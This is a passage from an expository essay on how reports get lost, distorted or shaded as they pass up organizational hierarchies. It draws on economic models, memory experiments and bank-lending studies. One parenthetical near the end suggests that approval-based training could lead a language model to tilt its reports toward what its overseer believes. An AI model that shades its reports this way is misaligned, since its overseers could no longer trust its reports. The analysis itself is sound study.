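The fractions in these models are assumptions, and the results can change sharply when the assumptions do. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn found this when they simulated one superior and one completely honest subordinate exchanging orders, questions and answers, each slightly garbled at random. A superior with poor information asks less relevant questions, so she gets less useful answers and asks still worse questions next time. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, the superior's control collapsed suddenly and permanently, and it collapsed in the other two when they were run for longer.

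In an earlier version of the model, answer quality was proportional to question quality, and control rose and fell without collapsing. The researchers considered this unrealistic because experiments on retelling suggest that people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. They raised the relationship to the power of 1.2, and the collapses appeared. The mechanism is plausible, since a badly informed superior may well not know what to ask. But the researchers chose the exponent, and they say the model "does not prove anything".

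Real organizations don't seem to lose the same fraction of everything at each level. A study William Ouchi reported in 1978 used 2,363 questionnaires to compare two kinds of control in 215 departments. In behavior control, a superior watches how people work, as the warehouse foreman does in Ouchi's *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). In output control, the superior looks at measured results. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, while behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi's further analysis suggested that behavior control depends on local conditions, in which case there is no reason to expect it to pass down a hierarchy.

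These results are a problem for any model with a single α, but they don't show that reporting numbers keeps top managers well informed. Ouchi measured whether a style of control carried over between levels, not whether the content of reports survived. His related work suggests another reason output control might carry over. A study of five levels found that managers used output control when they needed to provide legitimate evidence of performance, a need that managers at every level may share. Among 78 department store companies, the larger ones relied more on output measures. Large organizations may come to depend on the information that passes most easily between levels, whether or not it is what their leaders most need.

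A case from the US government also fits poorly with simple multiplication. Brookings' *Big Bureaucracy* describes how the department responsible for the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory grew from 10 layers of senior executives to 18 by the winter of 1998, when a story about espionage broke. If each of the 17 handovers between 18 layers passed on half the information, one part in 131,072 would reach the top. Yet by this account "half of Washington" had heard about the weaknesses at Los Alamos, and the difficulty was finding someone to hold responsible for them. The phrase is rhetorical, and one case can't refute a general tendency. But important news doesn't have to be summarized at every layer, and someone who thinks a matter is urgent may pass it on whole.

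Economists have also challenged the claim that control loss limits the size of firms. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that the height of the hierarchy sets no limit on size if employees can't tell when their superiors are checking on them, though loss of control may set one if they can.

A simplified version of their model shows why. An employee who is caught shirking loses his wage, so he works if his wage times the chance of being checked is at least the cost of his effort. Let that cost be 1, and let a manager with s subordinates check each of them with probability 1/s. Each subordinate then needs a wage of s. If a worker produces 8, the manager does best with four workers at a wage of 4 each, which leaves 4 × (8 − 4) = 16. The manager's superior does best with eight such managers at a wage of 8 each, which leaves 8 ×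 (16 − 8) = 64. Every added level makes the firm more profitable, and nothing in the model stops it from growing. If a worker produced only 2, the manager would do best with one worker at a wage of 1, which would leave 1, and the firm would have no reason to add a level.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dispute the result, saying it survives only with "brave additional assumptions". They cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. The dispute matters less for upward reports, because Calvo and Wellisz model whether people work. In the simplified version, a check reveals this without error, and nobody has to summarize anything. The model therefore shows that a tall hierarchy can keep its employees working, without showing whether leaders stay informed.

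Later work again proposed a limit on firm size, but for different reasons. In *Organizational diseconomies of scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990), a firm's inefficiency depends on the length of its hierarchy, and the cost of running that hierarchy limits the firm's size. In *Bureaucratic limits of firm size*, Canback (2003) tested for such costs using data on 784 large US manufacturers and found that diseconomies of scale were associated with lower growth and profitability, and economies of scale with higher. This is some evidence that large size has bureaucratic costs, but distorted communication is only one possible cause, and data on growth and profits don't measure how much a report changes between two layers. As late as 2015, Reitzig and Maciejovsky wrote in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* that little was known about how hierarchy affects the passing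 of information upward.

### The case for layers

Nearly every large organization has layers, which would be hard to explain if layers only lost information. Luis Garicano, in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), argues that they reduce the cost of knowledge. Some problems are common and others rare, and training everyone to solve all of them would cost too much, so workers learn to solve the common ones and pass the rest to specialists who have learned to solve harder ones. If 100 workers each meet ten problems a day and can solve 95 percent of them, the specialists handle 50 problems a day instead of 1,000.

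In this arrangement a worker can send the problem itself upward, instead of a summary of everything he did that day. But this works only if he recognizes that he has a problem he can't solve, which Garicano assumes in his model. The eight inspectors would not have sent anything up, since each thought he had dealt with his part correctly.

Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont make a different argument in *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994). In their model, everyone shares the same goal, and the organization wants to process a stream of information at the lowest cost. People who handle one kind of information repeatedly become faster at it, so dividing the work is worthwhile if it saves more time than communication takes. Suppose one analyst needs an hour for each of ten regional files, or ten hours in all. Ten specialists, each handling one file, need 40 minutes for the file and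 five more to write a summary, which their superior reads in five minutes. Total working time falls to eight hours and 20 minutes, and because the specialists work at the same time, the superior finishes reading after 95 minutes.

The example counts only time and assumes that the superior learns as much from ten summaries as from the ten files. If the summaries are sufficient for his decision, the layer is a clear gain. But if two regions have the same small problem and both specialists leave it out, he saves eight hours and misses something that one analyst reading all ten files might have noticed. The layer's value therefore depends on how often separate files contain pieces of the same problem, which neither model was designed to measure.

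Layers also take time to pass information along, so what reaches the top may be out of date. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* models organizations that can respond to this by letting lower offices make some decisions, using information that covers less but is more recent. Delegation allows larger hierarchies, although delay and administrative costs still limit their size, and the best hierarchies are smaller when conditions change quickly. Delegation also avoids some condensation, because a fact that a lower office can act on does not have to go up. It would not have helped with the machine, however, because no inspector could see the total risk from his own part, and somebody had to combine the eight figures.

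## Which content survives being passed on

If people at every layer tend to drop the same kind of content, a few handovers can remove it completely, while other content reaches the top almost intact. Downs's calculation, in which each official passes on half of what he receives, doesn't consider which half. Psychologists have studied this selective loss by passing texts along chains of people, and economists have studied it by looking at how banks decide on loans.

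### Retelling a story

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method called serial reproduction in *Remembering* (1932). One person reads a text and later writes it down from memory, a second person does the same with that version, and so on along the chain. Each person sees only the previous version, like a superior who gets only the report from the layer below. Bartlett also used repeated reproduction, in which the same person recalls a text several times, sometimes years apart.

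Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that begins with two young men going to a river to hunt seals. His readers were English, and much of the story was strange to them. According to *Bartlett (1932), stories*, from the documentation for Dallinger, a software platform for running experiments, Bartlett showed that a memory gradually takes on features of the person's own culture through reproduction. In the examples of repeated reproduction in Study Mind's revision notes, *Bartlett (Memory)*, readers turned the canoe into a boat and the seal hunt into fishing, and 17 out of 20 forgot or changed the title.

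Bartlett thought many readers had taken the text for an adventure story, according to a passage on Perlego. They quickly forgot whatever did not fit one, even if they had understood it when they read it. They also added connections between events that the text did not state. These additions made the story more coherent, so a later reader who had only the new version would have had less reason to suspect that anything was missing.

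For a long time nobody managed to replicate Bartlett's repeated reproduction results. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely and tested people after 15 minutes, after a week and, if they could still be reached, after six months. People forgot much of the story and, as in Bartlett's study, distorted it to make it more reasonable. Textbooks often draw too strong a conclusion from Bartlett. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that he did not think remembering was always inaccurate. Over five reproductions, people recall a familiar urban myth, the Vanishing Hitchhiker, better than "The War of the Ghosts", the story Bartlett used, as expected if the losses depend on how well a text fits what its readers already know.

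A manager who condenses a report usually has it in front of him, so he should lose less of the wording than Bartlett's readers did. But he still has to decide what matters, and he may well leave out details that don't fit the kind of case he thinks it is. In the tunnel example, a node that interprets its question as being about typical costs has no reason to include a flood in its answer.

Whether a message signals danger or safety can also affect how far it spreads. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* describes experiments in which people sent "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbors in a network while a disaster might or might not be about to strike. Safe signals spread faster, and whether a signal was true made no meaningful difference, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. *Individual and collective learning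 in groups facing danger* found that when a disaster was coming, false reassurances reached more people than true warnings in the first round, but fewer in later rounds. The players may have learned from the first round to take warnings seriously. Members of an organization that rarely has disasters get few chances to learn to do so.

The reporter's own state also matters, because two honest people can read the same material and give different warnings. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) had 146 people read articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then inform another person about it. Participants who had been put under stress beforehand became less concerned by the articles than the others did. The researchers point out that how people perceive a risk influences what they tell others about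 it, and therefore how those others perceive it.

### Drift toward what readers expect

Bartlett's experiments suggest that expectations shape a text at every handover. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out the cumulative effect over many handovers. They studied language, which each generation learns from people who learned it the same way, but they defined the learners abstractly, so their result also applies to a chain of reports.

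In their model, each person starts with a prior, the probability he gives each possible conclusion before seeing any evidence. He sees what the previous person produced and updates his prior by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. He then adopts a conclusion and produces something based on it for the next person.

Suppose an inspector has found a fault in a machine. He writes a note, someone who reads it writes another note for the next reader, and so on. Each reader thinks beforehand that there is a 10 percent chance of a fault. Each writer puts down his own conclusion, "fault" or "no fault", but 5 percent of the time he writes the wrong one by mistake. A reader whose note says "fault" should then put the chance of a fault at

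```
0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68
```

If the note reads "no fault", the chance of a fault is about 0.6 percent. Griffiths and Kalish first assume that people sample, meaning they adopt each conclusion with the probability they give it. A reader whose note reads "fault" would thus conclude 68 percent of the time that there is a fault. The table shows what share of readers would believe there is a fault at different points in the chain.

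| Reader | If the inspector found a fault | If he found none |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 64% | 4% |
| 2nd | 43% | 6% |
| 5th | 17% | 9% |
| 10th | 11% | 10% |

By the tenth reader, about 10 percent believe in a fault whatever the inspector found, the same share as would have believed in one without any note. Griffiths and Kalish proved that this return to the prior happens for any set of conclusions and any prior, as long as the chain can get from every conclusion to every other. It happens because the inspector's finding enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every reader's conclusion. The drift stops at the prior because, under Bayes' rule, if 10 percent of writers believe in a fault, their notes will on average lead 10 percent of the next readers to believe in one.

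This claim is stronger than the data processing inequality, which is only that a chain can't gain information about its source. Here the readers end up with the belief they started with, and may think they learned it from the notes.

If people always chose the more probable conclusion instead of sampling, each reader in the example would believe whatever the note said, because 68 percent is above one half and 0.6 percent is below it. Only writing mistakes would alter the message, and 67 percent of tenth readers would still believe in the fault. But the same rule can exaggerate a weak expectation. Suppose readers think "no fault" is only slightly more likely, at 60 percent, and half of the notes are useless, such as "inspected on Tuesday". Everyone who gets a useless note chooses "no fault". By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, about 95 percent of readers far along the chain would believe there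 was no fault, whatever the inspector saw. With sampling, the figure would be 60 percent.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior and draws conclusions in the same way, and that readers know how often writers make mistakes. It also assumes that each person sees only what the previous person produced, so nobody looks at the machine or reads the inspector's own note. Finally, it describes the long run, but most hierarchies have only a few layers. When people sample, clearer notes don't change the end point, but they make the drift much slower. If writers made a mistake once in a thousand notes, 95 percent of fifth readers would still believe the fault exists. In an organization with five layers, the quality of the reports may therefore matter more than where beliefs would end up after fifty.

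*Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007) supports the prediction in a simple case. In its experiment, each person learned a mathematical function from the previous person's responses, and the responses moved toward the learners' own biases as they passed from person to person. Learning a function in a laboratory is very different from passing on a report about a machine, though, and the participants could not check what they received against the original.

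### Chains that learned

Some chains get better as they go on. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) organized 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games without being told the rules, and had only two lives in each. In one game, the player had to pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. After each game, the player left a written message for the next person in the chain, and part of the player's bonus depended on how well that person did.

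The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. Later generations also needed fewer key-presses to win a level. The researchers compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played the games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player after about the same number of lives. The chains did so even though each new player had to start from the first level, while lone players could continue from the last level they had reached.

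The chains differed from Griffiths and Kalish's in two ways. First, every player could test the message. If it said that yellow squares were harmless and a yellow square killed him, he learned something no earlier player had told him. In the inspection example, this would be like letting every reader look at the machine too. Second, the text box already contained the message each player had received, so he could edit it, add to it or leave it alone instead of rewriting it from memory. Tessler and colleagues say they can't tell whether knowledge would have accumulated if each player had started with an empty box.

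The editable text seems to have protected the chains against weak players. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had completed, but often left most of the message in place, so the next player could still complete the whole game. Players who did well added and deleted more text than those who did badly. Over the eight generations, the median message grew from two sentences to six. If each layer of an organization added its own comments to its subordinates' report before passing it on, the report would grow in the same way, and with 1,000 field staff nobody at the top could read it all.

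Even these successful chains were selective. The messages kept accumulating rules and strategies, but later players added fewer sentences that admitted ignorance or described a particular experience, and the better players wrote fewer of them. Such sentences did not clearly help the next player. In a game that he could try for himself, "I don't know what the purple block does" was worth little to him, since he would soon find out. But if someone has to act on a report without being able to test it, the same sentence may be the most useful one in it. The habit of leaving it out resembles March and Simon's uncertainty absorption. (A language model sorted the sentences into types and agreed with the human coders on 78.5 percent of a test set, so the counts are approximate.)

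### Soft information

A player can write "avoid the yellow squares", and the next player will understand it. Other knowledge is much harder to write down. For example, after an afternoon at a factory, a loan officer may think that the owner is honest but won't be able to run a larger business. Such a judgment is soft information, which is hard to put into numbers or standard wording. The factory's audited profit is hard information, because it means much the same to everyone who reads it and an outsider can check it. The economist Jeremy Stein took the idea of soft information from Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 of knowledge that "by nature cannot enter into statistics".

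Stein (2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, modeled how a firm's structure affects what its employees bother to find out. In the model, a small firm with a single manager does well when information is soft, meaning that others can't verify it. The manager both investigates a project and decides on it, so he doesn't have to convince anyone else. In a hierarchy, an employee who investigates a project has to ask a superior, who can't verify his impression and may overrule him. Because he expects this, he has less reason to gather soft information.

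Suppose visiting the factory takes effort that the loan officer values at 3. The visit has a one-in-two chance of improving the decision, and a better decision is worth 10 to him. If he makes the decision, the visit is worth 5 on average, so he goes. If a superior makes it and follows the officer's impression only 40 percent of the time, the visit is worth 2, so he doesn't go. But if the visit could produce an audited figure that the superior would always accept, it would be worth 5 again. Stein therefore finds that large hierarchies perform better when employees can turn what they know into hard information at no cost.

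In this account, soft information never reaches the top because nobody collects it. An investigator who compared the report at the top with the original record would therefore find nothing missing.

Stein applied the model to bank mergers. When large banks buy small ones, lending to small businesses falls sharply, as one would expect if such lending relies on loan officers' impressions. But a merger can change a bank's size, managers and strategy as well as its hierarchy, so one has to look inside a single bank to separate out the effect of the layers of hierarchy.

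### Loan files in Argentina

*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) uses the credit files of all 424 corporate clients of a large multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each client, a loan officer collected financial figures from audited accounts. The officer also visited the firm, interviewed its managers and graded it from 1 to 7 on 18 points, such as the professionalism of its management. The bank combined the figures into an objective score and the grades into a subjective score. The file then went to whichever of five levels had to approve the loan. The lowest was the loan officer, who approved 113 of the loans.

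If the bank sends large firms to senior managers, and large firms have more informative accounts, those managers will rely more on accounts even if hierarchy has no effect. Liberti and Mian could deal with part of this problem because the bank's manual fixed the approval level before the officer began his detailed work, using 19 characteristics of the firm and the loan, with cut-offs and exceptions. They controlled for these characteristics and let the importance of each score vary with them. The remaining differences in approval level came mainly from the cut-offs, which can put two rather similar firms at different levels. They also compared firms that the same loan officer had examined, so that differences in skill between officers would not affect the result.

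Approvers at the top three levels gave more weight to the objective score and less to the subjective score than approvers at lower levels did. When a firm's objective score was one hundredth of a standard deviation higher, having a high level approve the loan raised the credit limit by about 0.8 percent. For the same difference in the subjective score, it lowered the limit by about 0.7 percent. If that relationship holds for a full standard deviation, a firm that its loan officer rated highly would get about half the limit from a high level that it would have got if that level had given the subjective score as much weight as the lower levels did.

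The weights changed suddenly between the second and third levels, apparently because of where approvers worked. Second-level approvers always worked in the same branch as the loan officer, and those at the top two levels never did. At the third level, 17 of the 54 approvals came from the officer's own branch and 37 from elsewhere, and the approvers elsewhere relied less on the grades. So an extra layer may do little harm if its members see each other every day. This test is less reliable than the main one because 54 firms were too few to include the usual controls.

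Approvers also discounted an officer's grades less if the officer had been at the bank for at least seven years, although that finding depends on the cutoff used for experience. They applied a larger discount to the more subjective grades, such as management quality, than to grades that could be partly checked against public data.

The soft information in these files survived in the sense that a distant manager could read the same grade for professionalism as the officer's colleague in the next room. But he didn't know what this officer meant by a 5, or how often firms with that grade had turned out well. Liberti and Mian's results fit this explanation and also Stein's, in which the officer puts less work into a grade when someone far away will decide. The researchers thought it less likely that officers deliberately distorted the grades, partly because distortion should also have shown up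 at the second level.

Liberti and Mian's data show how much weight approvers gave the grades, but not whether that weight was justified. If loan officers graded clients too generously because they liked them, distant managers were right to discount the grades. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels. They treat this result cautiously because Argentina fell into a severe economic crisis in 2001, and a default in those years may reveal little about how good a loan had looked in 1998. The data also exclude rejected applicants, so nobody can check whether the bank turned away firms that a loan officer had been right to recommend.

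### New layers in Indian branches

Skrastins and Vig (2019), in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, come closer to measuring what is lost when a layer is added. They studied a large Indian bank with roughly 2,000 branches. When a branch's deposits and loans stayed above a threshold for eight straight quarters, the bank upgraded it, which added a layer and put a more senior manager in charge. For loans small enough that the lowest layer could approve them both before and after the upgrade, they compared the change at upgraded branches with the change at the bank's other branches in the same district and quarter.

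After an upgrade, a branch issued 9.9 percent less in new loans of this kind, and the average loan was 5.4 percent smaller. The number of small retail borrowers fell by 4.5 percent. Delinquencies on the loans it made were 30 percent higher, and returns were 15 percent lower. Loan sizes also became more alike, as one would expect if the staff knew less about each borrower, since a lender who can't tell good borrowers from bad ones has to treat them similarly.

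Before an upgrade, the branch had to send larger loans to a regional office, but afterward the new manager could approve them at the branch. With the decision made closer to the borrower, the branch made more of these loans and produced more information about them. If upgraded branches had simply run out of good customers, lending would be unlikely to improve for large loans while worsening for small ones. But the staff may also have spent more time on large loans because the branch could now approve them, and neglected the small ones. In that case, the shift of attention would have caused the damage, rather than the extra layer between the borrower and the manager.

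The branches' gains on large loans did not make up for their losses on small ones. The bank as a whole may still have benefited, because upgrades freed its regional offices for other work. Its profits rose over the period, but Skrastins and Vig had no similar bank to compare it with and do not claim that the upgrades caused the rise.

Skrastins and Vig have data on loan outcomes, which Liberti and Mian lacked, but they don't have the reports. They infer from the worse loans that the branches had lost valuable information. They can't identify a judgment that a loan officer made and a manager ignored, or show that it was correct. They also can't tell whether the officers stopped collecting information or failed to communicate it.

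The harm was also much smaller in Indian states with more corruption, measured by the share of people who said they had paid a bribe for banking services. Most of those bribes were for getting a loan. A loan officer who takes bribes can praise a bad borrower's character, and a manager who reads the file can't tell that praise from an honest officer's. Where many officers take bribes, a bank loses less by ignoring what they say about character.

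## Why subordinates shade their reports

A loan officer who takes bribes is an extreme case of a common problem. Subordinates in almost every organization have the motive Wilensky described, because superiors decide promotions partly on what subordinates tell them. It is harder to measure how much this motive changes reports, because a researcher has to know both what the subordinate knew and what he passed on.

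### Ambition, trust and bad news

In an early study, *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read asked 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors in three industrial companies how difficult each manager's various work problems were. He treated each pair's agreement as a measure of how accurately the manager had informed his superior. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less the two agreed. The correlation was about −0.41, so ambition accounted for some 17 percent of the variation in accuracy. The link was stronger among managers who distrusted their superior.

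With only 52 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.6. Also, Read measured agreement, and two people can disagree even when neither has hidden anything. A superior may not have listened, or ambitious managers may seek out new jobs whose problems are hard for anyone above them to judge.

Experiments avoid this difficulty because the experimenter supplies the information and can see what the sender leaves out. In three experiments for *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974), Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts had people pass information to a superior, a subordinate or a peer. Senders reporting upward favored information that made them look good, but passed on more important, unfavorable information if they trusted the receiver. *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978), by O'Reilly, reported both field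 data and further experiments. Distrust of the receiver again led senders to suppress more information, especially if it reflected badly on them.

That last detail is the best evidence of a motive. Fulk and Mani, in a chapter on messages between subordinates and superiors, use "distortion" for any modification of a message, including honest shortening. Senders who were only saving space would have no reason to drop more unfavorable facts than favorable ones, or to do so more often for a receiver they distrusted. But the participants' promotions didn't depend on these laboratory exercises, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is at work.

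People also hold back bad news that has nothing to do with them. In a 1970 paper, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". They let students learn that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should phone home about good news or, in another version, bad news. The students were more willing to tell him that the news was good than that it was bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the design was meant to exclude other influences, such as the recipient's earlier behavior toward the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

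Later researchers have repeated the finding many times, and *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010) calls it robust. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transportation in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, except in Madrid. When it was unimportant, the kind of news made no difference. The finders had no career to protect and would never meet the addressee, which suggests that career concerns don't fully explain the reluctance to pass on bad news.

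The reluctance may therefore come from kindness or discomfort. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, found that messengers were most reluctant when the news was bad, whether the recipient had contacted them face to face, by text message or by email. This pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern with how the messenger would look. So an organization that stopped punishing bad news would still not hear all of it. But a subordinate who spares his superior's feelings has shaded his report, in the sense used here, only if he gains something by it, even just an easier conversation.

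### How much a biased reporter can convey

Economists have asked what happens when the superior knows about the reporter's interest and allows for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the message itself has no direct effect on either party's welfare and the receiver can't check it.

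Suppose a plant needs between $0 and $1 million for repairs, with every amount equally likely, and only the plant manager knows how much. Headquarters wants to pay exactly what the plant needs. The manager wants b more, where b is a fraction of $1 million. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the payment and the amount it wants, as in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024).

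If b is 0.05, the manager wants an extra $50,000. He can't credibly report an exact figure, because if headquarters believed exact figures he would add $50,000 to each. If headquarters subtracted $50,000, he would add $100,000. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, the manager reveals only which of several intervals the true figure lies in. (In a 2021 corrigendum, Kono and Kandori corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself stands.)

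The widths of the intervals follow from two conditions. Headquarters pays the midpoint of whichever interval the manager reports. And a manager whose need falls exactly on the border between two intervals must find the two payments equally good, so the amount he wants must be halfway between them. Together these make each interval 4b wider than the one below it. With N intervals, the lowest has a width of

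```
(1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N
```

This has to be positive, so 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. When b is 0.05, that expression equals 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the manager can convey at most three.

| What the plant needs | Report | What headquarters pays |
|---|---|---|
| Under $133,000 | "small" | $67,000 |
| $133,000 to $467,000 | "medium" | $300,000 |
| Over $467,000 | "large" | $733,000 |

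A manager who needs $120,000 would like $170,000. If he says "small", he gets $103,000 less than he would like, and if he says "medium", he gets $130,000 more, so he truthfully says "small". The categories are so broad that exaggerating would leave him further from the amount he wants. This breadth also makes them least precise for the largest needs, since "large" covers more than half the range.

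Without a report, headquarters would always pay $500,000 and typically be wrong by about $289,000 (the square root of the average squared error). When the manager can send one of three reports, the typical error falls to $126,000, which is still more than twice the amount by which the two sides disagree. If they disagree by $250,000 or more (b ≥ 0.25), even two intervals are impossible, so the manager's report conveys nothing.

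Headquarters knows the manager's bias and pays the average need within each interval, so over many repairs the plant gets what it needs and no more. But his reports lose detail, and both sides would be better off if he could commit to reporting exact figures. If headquarters mistook him for an honest reporter, it would accept his figures and overpay by $50,000 every time.

Real receivers may correct only partly for a sender's bias. For *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang had people play a game in which an informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision. As the theory predicts, less information got through when the players' interests were further apart. But senders told the truth more often than predicted, and receivers trusted them more than they should have.

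Read's ambitious managers may have had less in common with their superiors than the plant manager, who at least wants a bigger budget when the need is bigger. Someone who only wants promotion wants his superior to think well of him whatever the facts are. The MIT notes state that in any equilibrium, a sender whose preferences don't depend on the facts must be indifferent among all the messages he ever sends. If "everything is on schedule" earns more credit than "we are three weeks late", he will always say the first, and his superior will learn nothing from it. She can learn something only if both reports leave him equally well off, or if she can check them.

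### Adding a layer between biased people

The plant manager may instead report to a regional manager, who has his own bias and reports to headquarters. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) studied such chains with any number of intermediaries. They first considered pure equilibria, in which everyone responds to a given message the same way every time. In these equilibria, intermediaries can't improve communication, their order makes no difference, and making an intermediary more biased never improves it.

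An intermediary at any point in the chain will pass a message on unchanged if he prefers the payment it leads to over any he could get by substituting another message. In the example, "small" leads to a payment of $67,000, which is the plant's expected need, and "medium" leads to $300,000. If a regional manager who hears "small" wants the plant to get $100,000 more than it needs, his ideal payment is $167,000. That is closer to $67,000 than to $300,000, so he passes the message on unchanged, even though he is twice as biased as the plant manager. He would do the same with any bias up to about $116,000, upward or downward.

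At a bias of $150,000, he would change "small" to "medium", so the chain could no longer use three reports. It could still use two, "under $400,000" and "over $400,000", but headquarters' typical error would rise from $126,000 to $153,000.

This differs from Downs's arithmetic, where every handover removes a further share. Here, ten regional managers in a row, each with a bias under $116,000, could pass on the three reports as well as one could. Adding an eleventh with a bias of $150,000 would do damage, and he would do the same damage if he replaced any of the ten. Under these assumptions, the length of the chain matters only because a longer chain is more likely to include someone who is very biased. The model leaves out condensation and error by assuming that the messages are too short to need shortening and that everyone understands them perfectly.

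An intermediary can help when people sometimes randomize, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the plant manager wants $300,000 more than the plant needs. If he reported directly to headquarters, it would learn nothing. Now suppose his report goes through a regional manager who wants to pay $100,000 less than the plant needs. Formulas in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) give the following equilibrium for these numbers.

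The plant manager reports "small" if he needs less than $200,000 and "large" otherwise. The regional manager always relays "small" unchanged, but he changes "large" to "small" three times in eight. Headquarters gives the plant $400,000 when it hears "small" and $600,000 when it hears "large". The amount for "small" is that high because headquarters knows that many of these reports were originally "large". A plant manager who needs little is therefore willing to report "small". If he needs $100,000, for example, he wants $400,000, which is what "small" gets him.

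Headquarters is only slightly better off with a regional manager who falsifies reports than with no regional manager. Its typical error falls from $289,000 to about $271,000. The manager falsifies exactly three eighths of the reports, but Ambrus and colleagues argue that he needn't choose which ones at random. If the others are slightly unsure how stingy he is, he can follow a fixed rule and his choices will still look random to them.

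Other results also suggest that an intermediary's usefulness depends on who he is. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that whatever the expert's bias, some self-interested mediator would serve the superior as well as the best neutral one. But to find this person, an organization would have to know the expert's bias and the mediator's. Li (2010), in *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries*, considered people who may be objective or biased and who care about their reputations, and found that a biased sender is less truthful when he reports through an intermediary who may share his bias. Migrow (2018), in *Designing Communication Hierarchies*, found that a manager who can decide who reports to whom does best to group employees with similar biases.

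Headquarters can sometimes deter exaggeration by using two intermediaries in parallel instead of one. In an example by Ambrus and colleagues, the plant manager's bias is $100,000, and a lone regional manager with a bias of $800,000 would report every need as large. If the plant manager informs two such regional managers at once and both report to headquarters, headquarters can threaten to pay nothing when their reports conflict. Neither then gains by exaggerating alone, but both would gain by agreeing to exaggerate, because their reports would match.

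### Agreeing with the boss

A plant manager may shade a report because he wants a particular decision. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) concerns employees who don't care what the firm decides, but become dishonest because of how it pays them. Finding things out takes effort, so the firm wants to reward people who do it well. Often it can test a report only by comparing it with what the boss has found out herself. This is reasonable, since two people who both investigate carefully should arrive at similar answers. But an employee who has some idea of what the boss thinks can also pass the test by moving his report toward her view.

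For example, suppose an engineer estimates that a repair will cost $100,000 but has gathered from a remark that his boss expects $140,000. His bonus depends on how close his report is to her estimate. If he considers his calculation and the remark equally good clues to her estimate, he will report $120,000.

The manager does think the figure is $140,000, and she considers her estimate and the subordinate's equally reliable. If he had honestly reported his estimate of $100,000, she would have averaged the two and reached $120,000. Instead he reports $120,000, and she reaches $130,000. She has counted her own opinion twice, because his report already reflects it. She can't simply correct for this, since she doesn't know what he heard about her opinion. If he had known her exact estimate, he would have copied it, and she would have felt well informed even though she had learned nothing from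 him.

The firm could stop this by paying the engineer a fixed salary, but then he has no reason to do the calculation carefully. Prendergast's main point is that a firm can't have full effort and full honesty at once when it judges work in this way. The problem goes away if it can wait for the repair bill and pay him by how close he came to that. It is most serious for judgments that no later event will settle, such as whether a reorganization was wise. (Training rewards based on a reader's approval could affect a language model in the same way.)

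A boss can also reduce shading by keeping her opinion to herself until she has the report. Linda Ham's managers knew she had stopped the request for images, so anyone who asked for them again was contradicting her. Prendergast's model shows that this could have influenced McCormack or the engineers even if Ham never punished anyone for bad news, but it does not show that it did.

### Saying nothing

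An employee can also avoid the risk by not reporting at all. In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that silence is often organization-wide and that managers help cause it. Managers who fear negative feedback, or who believe that employees are selfish and that management knows best, tend to centralize decisions and create few channels for reporting problems. Employees compare experiences, conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless, and stay silent. The managers then hear no complaints and assume that employees agree with them.

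This was a theory without data. In 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin followed it with a study of interviews with 40 employees. Eighty-five percent remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, which could damage relationships they valued. The interviews show that this experience is common but not what share of concerns goes unraised, since the researchers did not count the concerns employees did raise.

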